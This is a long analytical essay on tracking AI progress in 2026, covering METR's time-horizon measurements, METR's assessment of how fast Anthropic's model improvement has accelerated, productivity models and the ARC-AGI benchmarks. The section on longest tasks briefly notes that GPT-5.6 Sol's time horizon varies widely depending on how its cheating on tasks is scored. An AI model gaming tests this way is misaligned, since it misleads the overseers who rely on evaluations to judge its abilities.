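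Coding tests may overestimate real-world ability because companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. Kwa notes that to avoid this, METR would need to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard. Goel adds that descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and that many of the longer ones involve cybersecurity and machine learning, skills that OpenAI has said it targets. Goel does not accuse companies of training for METR's chart, since they want these skills anyway. But if training on gradable tasks caused much of the speed-up, coding tests will show more acceleration than messy work does. Studies of developers at work are a better way to check whether this has happened.

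A model's time horizon on software tasks also doesn't necessarily hold for other skills. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

How long a task takes people may not even predict its difficulty for models across all programming. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, and found that a job's price was not correlated with the models' success rate. Better-paid jobs presumably take longer, so the models should have done worse on them. Kwa says he still doesn't know why they didn't. On METR's own tasks, human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time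 horizons* finds a noticeable kink in the relationship for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

### Hours of human work

A time horizon measures how much human labour a task would require, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A model with a four-hour horizon might complete a task that takes a person four hours in a few minutes, or it might fail.

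A model with a four-hour horizon will fail at about half of four-hour tasks, and an employer may not know in advance which ones, so the employer can't simply hand over every job shorter than four hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation. A better model might need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

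Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, makes reliability his main objection. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which he wrote after METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, he argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He says METR's tasks would still challenge the model at 80%, and even more at 95%.

Marcus is right that we can learn little about reliability from the 50% horizon, but METR can't get the figures he wants from its current tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than Time Horizon 1.1 has in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

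### Models beyond the longest tasks

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The result persuaded many people that AI was accelerating, but Lee points out that the interval around this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR also stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

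To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't, and its suite had too few that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

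The next models made the problem worse. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR leaves models above 16 hours out of its trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its own projections. The rule is sensible, since METR can't measure those models properly, but it means that the strongest models of 2026, which would be the best evidence of a further speed-up, don't affect the measured trend.

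For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. The higher figure is over four doublings above the lower one, which is more than a year of progress even at the rapid rate of one doubling every 89 days. The choice of scoring method could therefore make the model look far behind the trend or far ahead of it.

Some models also never get a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or skip it, because of limited capacity.

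Other evidence suggested that models could do much longer jobs. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. These jobs had very precise specifications, so they are consistent with Redwood Research's estimate of much longer horizons on easily checked software tasks. At this level of ability, "coding" may be too broad a category to measure with one number.

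METR has responded by broadening its tests. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

In a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and added an index called MCI to METR's measures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. That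 alone doesn't show a further speed-up, because exponential growth can continue with the same doubling time.

The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks.

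These results show that models are worse at judgement than at coding. They don't show whether judgement is improving more slowly, because an ability can start from a low level and improve quickly. To compare the rates, METR would need scores on the same judgement tasks from a series of older models, as it has for software.

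## Tracking AI's contribution to AI research

Time horizons and combined indexes measure what a model can do. Analysts can also track how much AI helps companies build better models, since faster research could speed up progress in every other ability.

Chris Painter of METR makes this case by comparing the tracking of AI risks to a dashboard. He argues that once AI is improving itself, people can't trust the other panels. Suppose the panel for cyberattacks shows that models are two years away from a dangerous ability at the current pace. If research then doubles in speed, the two years become one, even though the panel hasn't changed.

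METR investigated Anthropic for a similar reason. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that if AI greatly accelerated AI development, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly.

This is a good reason to watch AI's contribution closely, but the other panels would still be worth having. If AI mostly helps with problems whose solutions a computer can check, it could improve quickly at coding while barely improving at managing people, and only separate measurements would show the difference. AI's contribution is also harder to measure than performance on a test, because a few companies hold most of the evidence.

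### Share of the work, productivity and pace

People often confuse the share of research that AI does with how much more productive it makes researchers or how much faster the models improve. Anthropic has figures for all three, and they differ greatly.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's share of the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias in how Claude judges its own role would affect the result.

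AI's share also depends heavily on what counts as doing the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Three months later, the index put Claude's share of research leadership at 26%.

A rise from 1% to 26% need not mean that research goes much faster. If AI takes over 26 hours of a project that requires 100 hours of human work, the researchers need only 74 hours and finish about 1.35 times as fast. If AI's share instead rose by 26 points from 70% to 96%, the human hours would fall from 30 to four, and the researchers would finish 7.5 times as fast. Equal steps on the index can therefore have very different effects on speed. This calculation leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, and Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from such assistance.

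The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR took the figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

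In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticized the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Part of the difficulty is that "productive" can mean several things. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These answers are compatible if people spend some of the time they save on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

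Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of a fourfold productivity gain. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without getting tired. Those hours include meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful.

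Anthropic's staff reported being 12 times as productive, but on AECI its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before.

### From lines of code to research progress

Similar gaps appear with less subjective data. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

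Kwa (2026) tried to calculate the true gain in a note that gives his own view, with which some of his METR colleagues disagree. He divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. To be conservative, he assumes that AI helps only with the coding. He then uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^α × (other work)^(1 − α)

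The exponent α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median value that people he asked considered reasonable. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula makes the other work a partial bottleneck. More code always helps, but doubling the code raises research output by only 41%.

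The real bottleneck could be tighter or looser than that, so Kwa also uses a more general formula. It has an extra number, σ, for how easily code can substitute for other work. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. Solving the general formula for an eightfold rise in code gives these results:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
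| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (good substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers shift their time to that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding enormously more productive. A much smaller speed-up would produce the same increase in code when code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of their time coding. The gain in research output is nearly the same in both cases.

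The result changes if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it. They would then need at most twice as much code, but Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much. Kwa takes this as evidence against such a strict bottleneck, assuming that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. If they don't, the bottleneck could be strict and much of the new code unnecessary.

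Kwa takes this possibility seriously, and says people at METR use AI to generate lots of barely useful code that they wouldn't write by hand. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code.

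The pace of research also depends on compute, the processing power that companies use to run experiments. A researcher who now writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speeds up by the gain in researcher output raised to the power 0.55. Combining this with Cobb-Douglas gives the following estimates:

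| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Gain in researcher output | Gain in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's suggestion | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast. Any AI help with non-coding work would raise this. By the same formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research, and a true 12-fold gain would make research almost four times as fast.

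Faster research doesn't speed up model improvement by the same factor either. Models improve partly because companies discover better methods and partly because they train with more compute. Suppose each accounted for half of the old pace. If eight times as much code made better methods arrive 1.8 times as fast, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, models would improve only 1.4 times as fast.

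### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR therefore expected that any large acceleration at Anthropic would require much more of some other input. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

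They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from AECI is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If compute provided half of the old pace, as in the example above, and kept growing at the same rate, better methods would have to arrive 2.8 times as fast for models to improve 1.9 times as fast.

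METR was very uncertain, but guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Besides AI, hiring may have contributed to the acceleration. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the biggest cause and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

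Staff told METR that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although they saw early signs that this might change. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, so it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

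Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

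Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions are therefore a reason to be less certain in both directions.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

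### How the choice of models changes the result

METR's different ways of analysing AECI give results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% interval. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors for part of the period, in which case some of its acceleration wouldn't be industry-wide.

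Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR says its own estimate is higher because it had data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. These included three that the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

Unreleased models are worth counting when studying AI's contribution to research, because a company's researchers can use them months before the public can. These models provide the clearest evidence of acceleration, but they are also the hardest to check because outsiders can't test them.

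It is difficult to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump using public models alone. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only one point above the line.

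Mythos Preview may have done so well because it was larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier above Opus. If the jump came from extra compute, progress might slow again with later models, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before the jump.

The unreleased models count against this explanation, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the data still fitted well if the trend also became 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The multiple was 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for Mythos to affect research before the trend changed. These fits are informal, and dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise, but they show that a jump and a faster pace could both have happened. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's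 progress was about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

METR's confidence about compute doesn't fully settle whether there was a jump. dprkay points out that METR may have meant only that compute didn't cause the steeper trend, in which case compute could still have caused a jump at Mythos.

The doubling also depends on the baseline. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's own progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, although Epoch AI's analysis classes most of METR's comparison period as fast. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow, part of the doubling is a return to a more normal rate.

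METR notes that AECI could also overstate or understate progress for other reasons. It consists mainly of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate improvement in general. But it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months. The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks sped up substantially. The evidence that the pace doubled is much weaker, and the evidence on how much of the increase came from AI is weaker still.

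### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling. Cotra notes that the acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic publicly described itself as increasingly close to the threshold during 2026. In April, it said in its report on Mythos Preview that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. By early November, it was warning investors that it might imminently meet the threshold.

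METR thinks Anthropic may have been late to recognize the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

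Whether Anthropic has now crossed the threshold depends on how we read the policy. The estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its interval extends well to either side. Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is reasonable, because the policy also covers acceleration that the company expects, and METR saw a significant risk that progress would speed up further. Anthropic would fall short under a stricter reading that required AI by itself to double the pace, because on METR's central figures AI has increased it by a factor of only about 1.7.

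The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research work gives some reason to doubt that messier work has sped up as much.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published its assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the threshold.

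## Tracking the abilities thought to be missing for AGI

METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, which models already did well, had roughly doubled in speed. Someone interested in AGI could instead track the abilities that models still lack.

If AGI also requires abilities that models lack, faster gains in coding are only weak evidence of when it will arrive. This is easy to overlook when relying on benchmarks, because the abilities that models lack most tend to have the fewest useful scores.

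An analyst who wants to track a missing ability first has to decide what is missing, and well-informed people disagree about that.

### Newman's indicators

Newman chose indicators that would separate his slow scenario from his fast one. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which first appeared in January 2025 as *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, gives nine signs of the fast scenario that the public could observe:

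- Reasoning models become more reliable and improve on tasks without clear right answers.
- AI handles work that depends on a company's own context, such as planning a marketing campaign after studying its past ones.
- Models make fewer silly mistakes and become harder to trick.
- People widely use agents that pursue goals for hours in open environments such as the internet.
- Users give AI longer and longer jobs and find the results worth the wait.
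- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts, because AI adapts to a workplace as a new hire would.
- At least one larger model brings a broad advance, like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- Unexpected breakthroughs as important as reasoning models arrive about once a year.

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Even on that path, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. He left out the sign he considered most important, how much AI speeds up AI research, because he doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's work at Anthropic has since given them a partial view.

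The results by autumn 2026 were mixed. Programmers were giving agents substantial projects by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Both fit the fast scenario. But Newman thought that scenario would probably also require a breakthrough in continuous learning, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026) still listed learning from more than about a week of experience among the things models couldn't do. Newman had allowed for this kind of outcome, writing that AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two remaining weaknesses.

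Most of his indicators have no numbers attached, so two people could disagree about whether "widespread adoption" had happened in a given year. Data-centre spending is easy to count, but it measures companies' resources and confidence more than what their models can do.

### Lists of unsolved problems

People who doubt that AGI is near often point to unsolved research problems, including continual learning, hierarchical planning, data efficiency and reliability.

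Continual learning (Newman's "continuous learning") means gaining knowledge and skills while working and retaining them. Companies train a model and then freeze it, so it starts each job without what it learned on the last one unless someone supplies notes. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman compares models to workers who are always in their first hour at a new company.

Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into smaller goals, breaking those down further, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Someone organizing a conference has to book a venue, which involves comparing prices, and may have to move the whole event if every venue is full.

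Data efficiency means learning from few examples. Newman notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo was still working on driving in snow after its self-driving cars had logged millions of hours. Reliability matters because someone has to check the work of a model that often fails, and that checking can cancel out much of the benefit of using it.

These problems overlap. Companies train models on trillions of words, and no single project supplies nearly that much, so a model that learns on the job would also have to learn from little data. Newman adds that a model training by attempting tasks learns roughly one bit per attempt, namely whether it succeeded. That is tolerable for tasks that take a few minutes but hopeless for month-long projects.

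Other lists are quite different. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* offers prizes for new tests of the five abilities it says are most short of them: learning, metacognition (judging one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition. Newman himself admitted in August 2025 that he didn't know what current models lacked, only that they lacked something.

Items can also drop off a list without AGI arriving. Todd's April list included Pokémon, a children's game that takes several days to finish, and he said frontier models couldn't beat it. In July, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. We could count this as progress towards AGI, or conclude that beating Pokémon never required the missing ability. Continual learning has stayed on these lists longer than most items.

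### Whether language models lie on the path

In September 2025, Zvi responded in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* to claims that GPT-5's launch had disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. He argued that GPT-5 was on trend and a huge improvement over GPT-4. He also pointed out that AI had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which a panel of top forecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%.

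Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, replied that rapid progress was "indisputable" but said he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had used OpenAI's o3 for mathematics research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, and found them worse than he expected at acting independently and understanding what they were doing.

Ruthenis compares today's AI companies with Cyc, a project that tried to build intelligence by having experts enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc accumulated 30 million statements and cost about $200 million, but it did not succeed. AI companies now pay experts to write problems and show their reasoning, then train models on the results. He thinks this produces a growing collection of specialized skills that imitates general intelligence without having its structure. This resembles the "contingent" world that Burnham described, in which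 scores rise together because companies pay for work on each skill.

Zvi and Ruthenis were partly arguing about different things. Zvi's evidence shows that AI was improving faster than forecasters expected, which Ruthenis accepts. Ruthenis's claim about structure is hard to test, because he also says that a large enough imitation could behave just like a general intelligence. He gave about a 20% chance that language models would become a transformative technology or cause a catastrophe, and said that even then he wouldn't call them AGI. For a forecaster who defines AGI by what it can do, the structure matters only if it helps predict where progress will stop. Ruthenis did make a testable prediction of this kind, that companies would run out of compute before the imitation became good enough. His experience with o3 and Opus 4.1 is weaker evidence now that much stronger models exist.

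Both sides expected AGI to need new discoveries. Zvi reported that people inside AI companies agreed, but expected the discoveries to keep coming, as they had before. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the lack of continual learning clearly kept language models from being AGI. But he suspected adding it might not require larger models, and said nobody knew how hard that would be because people had only recently begun to treat its absence as a major obstacle.

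Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting, and that AI needs to use video and other sensory data to learn how the world responds to actions.

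Nesov and LeCun would therefore judge progress towards AGI differently. Nesov would watch for models that keep what they learn. LeCun would watch for systems that can predict what happens in the physical world, and would learn little from a longer coding horizon. If LeCun is right, the acceleration measured at Anthropic could be real without bringing AGI closer, unless the faster research also helps people find the right approach.

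### A score from ten abilities

Starting from human abilities is one way to avoid relying on a theory of how AI will develop. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Newman's target is different: AI that could replace people in 95% of economic activity. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues say their AGI score doesn't directly predict automation.

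The paper takes its abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. Each of their ten abilities is worth ten points.

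| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but memory and speed account for only two of the 30 points gained. At least 12 came from handling images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't do at all. The score for memory storage stayed at zero. Its tests include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and applying a formatting rule from earlier in the week.

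Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Within those abilities, planning and adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback) are worth one point each out of 100, so a model could fail at both and still score 98%. Someone who shares LeCun's view would object that judging whether a video is physically plausible is only a small part of the ten points for vision.

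*Measuring progress toward AGI*, the paper behind Google's prizes, criticizes earlier efforts, including this one, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. The underlying theory may also leave out things nearly everyone does well, because researchers found its abilities by studying how people differ.

### When the weakest ability counts most

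Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can be misleading. They compare a mind to an engine that is limited by its weakest part, and say that a model that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this idea into the score. In an ordinary average, a strength can make up for a weakness. It makes up for much less in a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fourati combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some even stricter than the geometric mean. On this combined measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% (he uses a slightly different total) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

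The stricter score puts GPT-5 much further from AGI but makes the improvement since GPT-4 look larger, because the score more than tripled instead of doubling. The choice of average would matter even more if memory improved. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage instead of 0%. On the published scores, this would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from about 15% to 54%. An analyst using the geometric mean would therefore report a dramatic acceleration that would barely be noticeable in the ordinary average.

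Some of that jump comes from how Fourati handles zeros. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using 1% instead would put GPT-5's geometric mean at about 39%. It seems safer to report the ten scores separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

These results also cover only two models, which give a single rate of progress, so they can't show whether that rate has changed. People have to grade the tasks by hand, which makes the score slow to update. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 paper's scores.

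### The ARC-AGI record

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to test for a missing ability. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to measure how well AI solves unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

Models scored 3.0% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025. Fourati reports about 18% for GPT-5 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*.

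ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a new game.

*Schema* (2026) explains the scoring. Each level has a baseline number of actions, set by people playing for the first time. If a model takes more actions than the baseline, its score for that level falls with the square of the ratio, so taking twice as many earns a quarter of the marks and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed to finish or that it finished very inefficiently.

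The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its release was 0.50%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in July. On 3 September, less than six months after the test's release, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Many reports instead gave Astra's score as 99.9%, which came from a different set-up. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%,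 which is still a very large gain.

OpenAI had complained in July that the standard set-up held its models back. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that using one approach for every model keeps comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable. People remember their own reasoning when they play, so the 99.9% may better reflect what Astra can do, but the 62.7% is more useful for measuring the rate of progress.

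### Whether models gained the missing ability

The record could mean that models have gained the ability to learn in unfamiliar situations, or that the test didn't capture that ability.

There is good evidence that Astra's improvement is real. The games in ARC Prize's evaluation weren't public, and in the 99.9% set-up Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra described how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This looks much more like working out a game than recalling an answer. It also weakens Newman's August 2025 argument that models' struggles with ARC-AGI puzzles were a reason to doubt they could learn new ideas from a few examples in a prompt.

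However, earlier versions of the test were partly solvable without general ability. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) describes a model with only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that scored about 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. GPT-5 in its high-effort setting scored only about 10% on the second version. Companies could also train models on large numbers of similar games, and outsiders can't check whether they have.

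The games are also much simpler than most real situations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize cautioned that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Astra did less well on messier tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that involves automating workflows.

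Both readings are probably partly right. Astra can work out the rules of a small, consistent world within one session, which models could barely do in March. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model will remember next week what it learned today. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that Astra depends heavily on having access to its earlier reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model uses a large working memory to make up for having no long-term storage, and warn that this won't scale to work lasting weeks.

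The record is also poor evidence of acceleration. ARC-AGI-2 scores took 16 months to rise from 3% to 95%, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by about 60 points in under six months, but these are different tests with different scoring. ARC Prize designs each version around what current models fail at, so scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise.

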